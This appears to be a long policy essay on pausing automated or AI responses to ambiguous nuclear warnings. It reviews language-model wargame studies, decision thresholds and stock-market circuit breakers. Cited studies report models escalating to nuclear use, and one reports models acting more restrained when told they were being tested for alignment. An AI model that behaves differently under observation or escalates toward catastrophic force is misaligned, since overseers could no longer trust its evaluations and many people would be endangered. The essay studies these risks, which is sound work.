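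Fadurudeen contrasts this with *Failure-Transparent Agents* by Zhu and colleagues (2026), in which an instruction to be open about failures cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. One possible reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues' software had tools that failed, whereas the weather assistant never received the alerts and had no error message to report. Fadurudeen recommends that the system itself distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". The equivalent for missile warning is a display that distinguishes a radar that detects nothing from one that has stopped reporting.

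When the model was given the alerts, it never gave false reassurance, but with neutral instructions it still reported a hazard on most quiet days, usually a minor one. Adding one sentence on what to do when there were no alerts cut those reports from 28 of 32 to 10 of 32.

In another condition, the model received no special instructions, just a question about what someone should do to prepare in a particular place. In all 69 alert cases, it asked what the person was preparing for. This was the closest the model came to pausing in the study, but it was asking the person to clarify the question and did not ask whether there was an alert.

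The study also repeated one of NORAD's mistakes. An early version of the data contained ten tsunami warnings that were all official tests. Fadurudeen found this out only because the model identified one of them as a test. The weather product did not check whether an alert was real, so it could have shown users a test as a genuine warning.

This is a small study of one model. Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled the responses alone, and rewrote the categories after a first round of labelling. The rewrite lowered the full product's rate of false reassurance from 9.1% to zero. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so the final set probably under-represents short-lived warnings. The set also has no alerts with the highest severity rating, and the most dangerous warnings are hard to collect even where real warnings are plentiful.

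It also shows how easily a test of a safeguard can give the wrong result. In a 16-case pilot, the disclosure instruction seemed to eliminate false reassurance. An automatic text search on the full data then suggested that the instruction cut the rate from 21.7% to 5.8%. Labelling by hand showed no reduction, and the search had missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring responses. A defence ministry that relied on either of the first two results would have adopted a pause that did not work.

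### The same question five times

The largest test of models on nuclear policy comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) contains 9,514 prompts, made from 151 scenarios by changing the country the model was advising and, in some cases, adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order.

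Just over half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. All five answers matched on 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Share of crisis answers with all five runs the same | Share mixing nuclear and non-nuclear options |
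|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5-300B | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness, so some disagreement between runs was expected. That disagreement is still a problem for an adviser who asks only once. If a model had a 20% chance of choosing a nuclear option in each run, a single run would miss the risk 80% of the time, and five runs would all miss it about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

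An engineer could use the inconsistency as a warning sign by running the model several times and halting if the answers differ. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced non-nuclear ones, so this rule would have stopped most of them. It would help much less with a model that gave the same bad answer every time. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9% of crisis answers.

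The benchmark can't show whether inconsistency reflects doubt about the evidence, because no option let the model ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and the lack of a human comparison group. In a smaller check, they added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 crisis answers. Across the whole check, most of the alternatives the models proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. "None of the above" is a poor substitute for an explicit option to wait, and some models might have asked for more evidence if the format had invited it.

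### Payne's simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

They chose from 30 actions. Payne scored each one from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

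| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 175 | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
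| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

For GPT-5.2, the median of the highest score reached in each game was 175 in crises without a deadline and 900 in crises with one. The change is striking, but the gaps between scores are arbitrary, so 900 is not about five times as dangerous as 175. The scale also places a threat to destroy cities above several actual nuclear strikes. No action has a score of 900, which is the midpoint between 850 and 950.

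Accidents also pushed the figure up. When a model chose an action scored at 125 or more, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Using those choices instead lowers the median for games with a deadline from 900 to about 790.

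A bigger problem is that Payne did not run the same crisis with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power. The games with deadlines included one in which a rival seemed to be preparing a nuclear first strike and hesitation meant "total annihilation", and another in which defeat meant the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the deadline, the higher stakes, the encouragement to consider nuclear weapons, or all of these. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate these causes but thinks the deadline is the best explanation, because each model behaved in a recognisable way across different scenarios.

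The effect was not universal either. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline, and it won all its open-ended games by escalating further than its opponents.

None of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any of them chose was returning to the starting positions, in 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that the models may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a model that conceded would probably have lost under the game's rules. The side that took the stronger action usually gained territory, enough territory won the game outright, and in games with a deadline the side holding more at the end won. No deaths counted against the winner. The result shows how models may behave when their instructions reward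 winning, as the instructions given to military software could too.

The most relevant evidence on whether a machine could pause is what the models wrote before they acted. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened the enemy's cities on the same turn. In a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Gemini wrote that an opponent's empty threats might be cover for a real strike, but still predicted the opponent would hold back.

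The models could therefore express a relevant doubt without acting on it. The game had no mechanism for holding an action until the doubt was resolved, and no option to wait for a better report. Designers who want a pause would have to connect expressed doubt to an interlock. They would also have to establish that the doubt was appropriate, since a model might express doubt on every turn.

### Asking a model to think about de-escalation

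Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, are more optimistic. Their paper *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) showed that simple changes could make a model much less aggressive. They adapted an earlier wargame in which one model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days and chooses from 27 actions. Actions score from −2 for peace negotiations or disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation.

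Each version ran ten times. Telling the model to write down its thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. A prompt to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut the score by 28%, while a summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. Reducing the randomness of the model's output almost to zero, without changing the prompt, cut the score by 48%.

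Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, which goes further than their evidence. They used a single small model, Mistral-7B, and a neutral starting scenario with no invasion or cyberattack. They reasonably chose a model with little safety training as a hard test, but that choice leaves open how much the prompt would change an already more cautious model. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other objectives.

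Above all, the prompt specified what the model should think about. It would presumably have encouraged de-escalation during a real attack as well as during a false alarm, so the study does not show whether the model could distinguish the two. Elbaum and Panter write that language models cannot determine whether relevant context is missing, and their prompt does not address that weakness.

| Study | Restraint | Consistency | Recognised doubt |
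|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Share of answers choosing a nuclear option | Agreement across five runs | Not measured; no option to ask for information |
| Payne | Highest action in each game | Hardly measured; few comparable games | Models wrote down doubts, but could not wait for evidence |
| Elbaum and Panter | Average escalation score | Spread across ten runs | Not measured; the prompt favoured de-escalation regardless of evidence |

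### Have newer models changed the picture?

Most of these models are no longer current. Two of the studies tested GPT-5.2, but OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 5 and also offers the stronger Claude Fable 5.2. Google has replaced Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 4. DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen also have newer versions. Mistral-7B was already a small model when Elbaum and Panter chose it. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a system bought by an armed force today would behave.

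*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a newer test of 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start a war, in scenarios that varied in the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were "tested for alignment with human values". Every model's average dropped, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

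The sentence also changed which factor most influenced the models. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. So a model that appears restrained in an obvious safety test might be less restrained in use. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive, and real tests may be less obvious. But if one sentence can change restraint this much, a result like Elbaum and Panter's may partly reflect a model's guess about what the tester wants to see.

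The language a model reasons in can have a similar influence. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game, presented to models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, in which a nuclear launch wins at once and the enemy can't retaliate. In one version, the model's side is already far ahead and doesn't need to launch. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

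These newer tests still measure restraint or consistency. In all of them, the model receives the facts of the situation and has to decide how much force to use, and none includes a warning that might be false. There also appears to be no public crisis test of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

Another test that came close was *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy game in which models launched nuclear weapons in 46 matches. The game included an early-warning signal, but only for a player who could see an enemy silo at the time. The signal never appeared in the recorded matches, so the loser never knew that a missile was coming. *Age of LLM* calls testing the signal a natural next experiment.

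Comparisons with humans are also rare. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game included no nuclear options or false warnings.

### An experiment on ambiguous warnings

To measure recognised doubt, an experiment would have to vary the strength of the evidence, give participants a real option to wait, and test people and models on the same cases.

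1. *Participants.* Researchers recruit 100 serving or recently retired warning officers and test several current models. They also test a simple program that holds unless two independent sensors report an attack, to see whether either group does better than a basic rule.
2. *Cases.* Each participant judges 24 simulated warnings. Six are clearly false, six are clearly real, and 12 are ambiguous. The simulator has known error rates, so researchers can calculate the chance of an attack in each case. In the ambiguous cases it lies between 20% and 80%.
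3. *Choices.* Participants can report an attack, dismiss the alarm, or hold and request one further item, such as a radar report, a check on the satellite or a list of current exercises. They see the item and choose again. At each step they also estimate the chance of an attack.
4. *Deadlines.* Half the cases have a deadline, which researchers assign at random so that every case appears both with and without one. They vary the description of the stakes separately. Minutes mean little to a language model, so the deadline also limits how many further reports a participant can request.
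5. *Missing data.* In four of the ambiguous cases, the radar has stopped reporting, but the display says so in only two of them.
6. *Repetition.* Each model judges every case many times, in different wordings, with and without a sentence saying that it is a test.

The main score would be the percentage of ambiguous cases in which participants hold, minus the percentage of clear cases in which they hold. Officers who held in 70% of the ambiguous cases and 20% of the clear ones would score 50. A model that never held would score zero, and so would one that held in 95% of both, even though it would look very cautious. Comparing scores with and without a deadline would show how time pressure affects participants' response to doubt they recognise, without the confusion in Payne's games.

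The officers would make 600 judgments on ambiguous cases with a deadline and 600 without. If every judgment were independent, about 360 in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of holding from 70% to 60%. They need more because judgments by the same officer tend to be similar.

Attacks would be far more common in the experiment than in reality. Researchers should therefore tell all participants what share of the cases are real attacks, or the results would partly reflect guesses about that share. They should also check what information each participant requests, because asking for a second reading from the satellite that raised the alarm would count as holding but add little new evidence.

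Because the attacks would still be simulated and the officers would know it, the results could not predict how often either group would miss a real attack, but they could show whether doubt leads to a useful pause. If the officers' score held steady under a deadline and the models' score fell sharply, that would favour keeping the decision with people. The opposite result would favour building the pause into machines. If both scores fell sharply, more time would probably help more than changing who decides.

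## What a pause costs and when it should end

An officer who holds in an ambiguous case may still be making the wrong choice. Holding makes sense only if waiting is likely to do less harm than launching or standing down, and the four camps disagree about how much harm each would do. People who reject the pause think a delay of a few minutes could leave a country unable to retaliate. People who want longer decision times think the harm from delay is small, or that governments could make it small.

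### Launch, pause or hold fire

Suppose a government rates the harm from launching on a false alarm at 100, and the harm from failing to launch before a real attack lands at 10. The second figure excludes deaths from the attack, because launching can't stop missiles already in flight. It includes only the harm added by the delay, such as the loss of silo missiles and a greater risk that nobody survives to order retaliation.

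If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, launching has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − *p*), and holding fire has an expected cost of 10 × *p*. Launching is better when:

100 × (1 − *p*) < 10 × *p*, or *p* > 100 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.91

In the earlier example of an alarm during a crisis, the chance of a real attack was 78%. At that probability, the expected loss is 22 from launching and 7.8 from holding fire. A government with these values should hold fire even though an attack is more than three times as likely as a false alarm.

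The government can also pause to get more evidence. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states this rule for two possible answers when both kinds of error are equally bad. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining, the system should answer "yes" when the probability that "yes" is correct is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and decline in between.

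The same reasoning works when one error is worse than the other. Suppose pausing causes a loss of *d* and then reveals the truth in time to act on it. Pausing is better than holding fire when *d* is less than 10 × *p*, and better than launching when *d* is less than 100 × (1 − *p*). So the government should pause when *p* is between *d* ÷ 10 and 1 − *d* ÷ 100.

| Cost of pausing (*d*) | Hold fire if *p* is below | Pause if *p* is between | Launch if *p* is above |
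|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 and 0.92 | 0.92 |
| More than about 9.1 | 0.91 | Never | 0.91 |

A government that pauses, unlike one that decides to hold fire, keeps the option of launching, so it has to wake the president, alert the crews and wait for the radar. The two choices look the same for the first few minutes because no missile leaves its silo. A single alarm on an ordinary day has well under a 1% chance of being real, which doesn't justify even the least disruptive pause in the table.

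All these numbers are illustrative, and the costs behind them are political judgments, because no test can establish how much worse it is to start a nuclear war by mistake than to retaliate late. The calculation also assigns no cost to a justified launch. A president who thought launching early would provoke a second wave of missiles against American cities would have to add one. If that cost exceeded 10, launching before the attack landed would never be the best choice, however certain the warning.

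### What the wait has to deliver

The cost of a pause usually depends on whether the attack is real. During a false alarm, a pause might mean only a lost night's sleep and some visible activity at bomber bases, but during a real attack it could mean losing missiles. *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for setting the thresholds when these costs differ. If a pause costs 0.5 during a false alarm and 5 during a real attack, the government should pause when *p* is between about 0.09 and 0.95.

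The evidence must also be able to change the decision. Suppose a radar checks the 78% alarm and, like the independent sensor in the earlier example, is wrong 1% of the time. If the president followed the radar, the expected loss from its mistakes would be about 0.3 (0.22 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.78 × 0.01 × 10). Holding fire without waiting for the radar would have an expected loss of 7.8, so the report is worth waiting for if the delay adds an expected loss of less than about 7.5.

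If the radar instead confirmed half of the satellite's false alarms, its confirmation would raise the chance of an attack only to about 87%. That is still below the 91% threshold, so the president would hold fire whatever the radar showed and would have no reason to wait for its result.

All of this depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each class can do better. These errors matter most when the loss from pausing is high. If that loss is 8, the range of *p* that justifies a pause is only 12 percentage points wide, and nobody can estimate the chance of a nuclear attack that precisely.

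### When to stop waiting

The penalty for pausing can change from one moment to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in a form that allows a different penalty for each case. In a missile attack, the penalty would rise as the warheads approached, so the range of uncertainty that would justify a pause would narrow and then disappear.

If no new evidence arrives and the chance of attack is 78%, the government should pause until the cost of waiting reaches 7.8 and then hold fire. At 95%, it should pause until that cost reaches 5 and then launch. A timer that lets a launch go ahead when it runs out therefore treats every unresolved alarm as if it were above the 91% threshold. With these costs, the government should hold fire after most unresolved alarms.

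If waiting does no additional harm until a deadline, there is no reason to decide early. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines statistical tests that earn the same reward for reaching a conclusion at any time before a deadline. For one standard kind of data, the best test never rejects its starting assumption before the deadline. A president gains little by launching before the deadline, so the same reasoning favours using the full time. This reasoning is less useful for the shortest attacks. Sankaran gives missile flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory.

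Mathematics can't determine how much time is worth, however. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) proves that any rule for when to stop gathering evidence is optimal under some assumption about how much harm delay does. An official who fires after five minutes and one who waits for an explosion could both be following an optimal rule if they disagree about the harm of waiting another minute.

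A government could also respond to an alarm in stages, moving its leaders to safety early and leaving the launch decision until last. The model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* similarly allows for several kinds of alert.

### What surviving forces change

The loss of 10 from failing to launch in time depends on which forces and commanders would survive the attack. If hidden submarines and protected communications cut it to 2, the government should launch only when *p* is above 98%. Pausing would then never be worth more than about 2, because that is the most the government could lose by holding fire. Surviving forces therefore reduce the need for both a quick launch and a sophisticated pause. Proposals to end launch on warning assume that this loss is low, or that governments can lower it.

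Now suppose that a country has a few missiles at known sites and leaders who would probably die in the first strike. If it put the cost of waiting at 50, its threshold would be 67%, and it would launch on the 78% alarm that the other country would ignore. Even if both governments were equally horrified by the idea of a mistaken launch, software designed for the first country would be dangerously slow for the second, whose own software would be dangerously quick for the first.

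Faster computers are a poor substitute for forces that can survive an attack. Sankaran recounts that in the early 1950s the United States began developing SAGE, a computer network that directed fighters and missiles against Soviet bombers. It had 24 command centres and cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project. The Air Force later concluded that Soviet missiles could destroy SAGE long before the first bombers crossed the Arctic Circle, and the centres closed.

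### Where stopping is safe

The *safe-state problem* is that a system needs a safe condition to pause in, and some military systems have none. A self-driving car can pull over, but an air-defence system that stops may let a missile through.

| Decision | If it acts wrongly | If it waits wrongly | Can it act later? | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Starts a nuclear war | Loses some forces | Yes, if enough survive | Hold fire |
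| Intercepting a missile far from air traffic | Wastes an interceptor | The missile hits | No | Fire |
| Shooting at an unidentified aircraft | May kill passengers or friendly crew | May lose a ship or base | Perhaps, for a minute or two | Depends on air traffic and the threat |
| Striking a fixed building | May kill civilians | The target stays in use | Usually | Hold fire |
| Striking a moving target | May kill civilians | The target may escape | Often not | Hold fire unless it is an immediate threat |

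The threshold formula works for these decisions too. If wasting an interceptor counts as a loss of 1 and letting a missile through counts as a loss of 100, the system should fire whenever the chance of a real missile is above about 1%, so a default of inaction would be indefensible.

Deciding whether to pause is much harder with aircraft. The crew of the USS Vincennes killed 290 people by firing at an airliner, and the USS Stark lost 37 sailors after holding fire. If those were the death tolls to expect from the two mistakes, a crew should fire only if it was at least 89% sure of an attack (290 ÷ 327). If the crew expected an attack to kill 200 sailors, the threshold would fall to 59%. Counting only deaths is crude, but it shows why neither firing nor waiting is a safe default near a civilian air route.

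Designers can build a system so that one part pauses while the rest keeps running. An air-defence battery could hold fire on anything it classified as an aircraft and continue to intercept ballistic missiles. But this depends on correct classification, and in 2003 the Patriot's software misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. Commanders would also need to avoid using the automatic mode where friendly aircraft were flying.

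The case for waiting is strong in target selection, because an attacker can usually strike a building a day later, after someone has looked at a recent image of it. In Minab, a day's delay would have reduced the surprise of the American forces' first attack, but it might have saved more than 150 people. The case is weaker when an enemy is about to launch missiles from the building, but then the attacker should have current evidence of that.

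### How others could exploit the pause

An enemy that knows a defender will pause when the evidence is ambiguous has a reason to create ambiguity before it attacks. It could interfere with sensors or hold so many exercises that real preparations look routine. This would help a great deal against a country that a first strike might disarm, but little against one with hidden submarines that could still retaliate.

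The defender could treat interference as a sign of attack, since several independent sensors would rarely fail at once in peacetime. That would make the pause harder to exploit, but it would help anyone who wanted to provoke a launch.

Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, examines the danger of a third party starting a war between two nuclear powers. During the Cold War, the main fear was that a small nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the superpowers. Johnson thinks that less sophisticated groups probably can't yet attack early-warning systems electronically, but that AI will make such attacks easier.

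Johnson's main example is from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too, and Israel's defence ministry then pointed out that the report was false. The episode shows that a minister can react before checking a report, but a tweet is weak evidence of how leaders would decide whether to launch.

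A pause is a good defence against this kind of provocation, because the third party would have to sustain the deception while officials checked other sources and called the other capital. A government will therefore want a longer pause if it mainly fears deception than if it mainly fears a disarming attack. This conflict is easier to manage if its forces can survive an attack, because it can then wait longer and still retaliate.

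### When only one side pauses

Two automated systems could turn a small mistake into a crisis by reacting to each other. Suppose each responds to the other's military preparations with preparations 20% larger. If a false alarm leads one side to make preparations of size 1, the other responds with 1.2, the first with 1.44, and so on.

If one side pauses to check and then responds with a step half as large as the one it saw, each full exchange shrinks the preparations to 60% of their previous size (1.2 × 0.5), even though the other side is as aggressive as before. A one-sided pause can therefore stop an accidental escalation if the pausing side's restraint is strong enough to offset the other side's overreaction.

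A pause is much less helpful if the other side really intends to attack. In the nuclear matches of *Age of LLM*, the winner was the only player to launch. *Age of LLM* attributes this pattern largely to the game's rules, and the loser never had a warning to pause over, so the matches are weak evidence that the side that holds back loses.

A pause on one side can also make the other side safer. Suppose that half the risk of attack a country perceives in a crisis comes from a mistaken launch by its rival. If the rival adopted a reliable pause, the chance that a single alarm was real would fall from 78% to about 64%. The country would have to know about the pause and believe in it, but the risk that an enemy could exploit the pause is a reason to keep it secret. A government might announce that its system waits for independent confirmation without revealing which signs of trouble make it wait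 longer.

*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) finds some evidence that automated threats provide a coercive advantage. Announcing a pause also gives up any such advantage, so a government that wants it will see the pause itself as a loss.

### Automatic pauses on stock markets

Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses, called *circuit breakers*, since 1988, and traders have strong incentives to exploit them. American exchanges introduced theirs after shares fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. According to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), they are meant to halt trading when a severe fall may exhaust liquidity, leaving too few people willing to trade.

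Under the current American rule, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. Software receives a new index value every second, and nobody has to judge whether the fall is reasonable.

Regulators and exchanges took several attempts to find these thresholds, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). In October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% triggered the first halt under the rules then in force. Shares kept falling after trading resumed, and a second halt 24 minutes later closed the market for the day. Regulators decided that the thresholds were too low, and exchanges raised the first one to 10%. In May 2010 the market fell about 9% and rebounded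 within minutes without a market-wide halt, and the exchanges afterward lowered the first threshold to 7%.

China repeated the mistakes of 1997. Its circuit breaker, which took effect on 4 January 2016, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the main index fell 5% by 9:42 a.m. SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reports that when trading resumed, the index took two minutes to reach a 7% loss, while the German broadcaster DW put it at one minute. The market closed 29 minutes after opening, its second early close that week, and the regulator suspended the rule that night.

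The regulator blamed a *magnet effect*, in which investors hurry to sell as prices approach the level that triggers a halt, but did not think the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump. The currency had also fallen sharply that day. Analysts quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) thought the thresholds were too low and too close together. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined both days and found that the halts did not stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

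### Do traders rush to beat the halt?

The US stock market's circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as the pandemic spread. Researchers disagree about whether traders rushed to sell before the halts.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found a magnet effect in both a mathematical model and market data. In the model, some investors sell early because a halt would prevent them from selling when bad news arrives. Their selling pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes the data, which covered trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As prices approached the threshold for a halt, they swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased.

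The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. For example, the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching 13%. These examples are weak evidence, because a magnet effect could make a halt more likely without making it certain. The group was also partly assessing its own members' rules, since it consisted of exchanges, an industry regulator and advisers from financial firms.

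WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trades just before the March halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold, but noted that the market then stabilised near it on three of the four days. On 16 March the index had fallen 7% one second after the market opened, which left traders almost no time to rush to trade before the halt.

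The effect may depend on how close the threshold is to ordinary price movements. American shares had fallen 7% within a day only 16 times since 1962, so traders seldom had to think about the halt. China had a lower threshold and a more volatile market. Chen advises basing thresholds on how much prices normally move, and looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working instead of relying on price alone.

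The evidence about what happened after the American halts is better. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but the halts encouraged people to buy the worst-hit shares and helped stabilise the market. The working group also found that the halts calmed trading. Chen saw no obvious signs that the market had been malfunctioning before the halts, and thought it would probably have been fine without them.

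Pauses have become routine in South Korea's stock market. A measure called a *sidecar* stops computerised program trading for five minutes after a sharp move in futures prices, while individual investors can keep placing orders. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, counted 43 sidecars on the main market by the end of July, compared with 26 during the 2008 financial crisis. On two days that week, prices kept falling after the sidecar until a circuit breaker halted the whole market.

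Critics told Lee that investors may rush to trade before a sidecar begins and that orders may build up while it lasts. The economist Shin Se-don replied that the market had been overheated and a correction was inevitable. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) reported in July that the usual rebound on the day after a full halt had become less dependable. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reported that the market halted for 20 minutes on 6 November after an 8% fall, the tenth such halt of the year. If bad news keeps pushing prices down, a pause can only postpone the fall.

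When a major share's price moves sharply, Hong Kong's stock exchange lets trading continue for five minutes within a limited price range rather than halting it. A military equivalent would let a system continue with steps that commanders can reverse, such as moving leaders to safety, while blocking irreversible ones.

### Where the comparison fails

A financial exchange can stop buyers and sellers at the same moment. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) treats the circuit breaker as a remedy for a coordination failure in which a run on the market sends prices spiralling downwards. Rival armed forces can fall into a similar spiral if each fears that the other will strike first, but no authority can halt them both. Coordination was imperfect even in the markets in March 2020, when staff at the futures exchange CME had to halt trading manually after a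 telephone call. They did so about a minute after each halt began, and roughly 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

A trading halt also has a much simpler trigger, a 7% fall in a share index, whereas a missile warning requires an estimate of what the signals mean. Missiles may be in flight during a military pause, but a trading halt carries no such danger. Exchanges can also undo some mistakes, as when they cancelled about 5,000 options trades that went through after the March 2020 halts had begun.

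Most importantly, exchanges can learn from experience. American exchanges changed their thresholds after the trading halts in 1997 and again after the crash in 2010, and China withdrew its rule after four days. A nuclear power can't adjust its threshold after a pause fails in a real attack.

The magnet effect may still have a military equivalent. If commanders knew that software would block strikes once a crisis reached a certain level, they might order them just before that point. Designers could reduce that incentive by setting the trigger well above the level of routine exercises and minor clashes, and by letting forces defend themselves during the pause. To test whether commanders hurry, wargames could give some teams a pause with a known trigger and others no pause.

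### Evidence that would settle the question of cost

Governments could measure part of the risk of pausing by using exercises and simulations to estimate how many weapons, communication links and authorised leaders would remain if the order to retaliate came before the attack landed, an hour afterwards or a day afterwards. If the estimates barely changed with the delay, the argument that a pause endangers retaliation would be much weaker. If the estimates showed that nobody would be left to give the order, advocates of a longer pause would have to address that before asking anyone to adopt one. The results would probably remain secret, but independent reviewers with clearance could check them.

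The effect on enemies is harder to measure. Archives and intelligence might show whether enemy planners expect a delayed response and have built an attack around it. Researchers could also use wargames to compare how often players attack an opponent who pauses with how often they attack one who doesn't, both when the opponent has forces that would survive the attack and when it has none. Players who aren't risking their own cities might be bolder than real leaders, so the differences between versions of the game would be more informative than the number of attacks.

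These results could then go into a single comparison. Suppose a pause would remove a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. If a deliberate nuclear attack would be about as bad as a war started by accident, the pause is worthwhile unless it raises the annual chance of a deliberate attack by more than 1 in 5,000. Neither probability is known today, and experts may never agree on either, but the comparison at least identifies what they disagree about.

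Better evidence can't settle how to weigh a mistaken launch against a late retaliation. For the 78% alarm, launching is the better choice only if a mistaken launch is less than about 3.5 times as bad as retaliating late. A president could decide on that ratio in peacetime, with advice and without a deadline, and designers could then set the system's thresholds to match.

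## Who may override the pause, and who can check it

A government could set its thresholds calmly in peacetime, but a frightened commander could still switch off the pause in the first minutes of a crisis. The STRATCOM manual on missile warning allowed something similar when it let a site commander cut the two-step release rule to one step. A rival may also doubt that the pause exists and plan as though it didn't. Opponents of the pause want commanders to be free to remove it, while those who would build it usually want an interlock that no single commander can bypass. Most governments have promised only human control, which doesn't settle who may override the pause or how a rival could check that it exists.

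### What seven governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The promises collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* differ on which steps humans must control.

| State | Wording | Does it cover warning and advice? |
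|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain and France | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use (2022) | Yes, if the action counts as critical |
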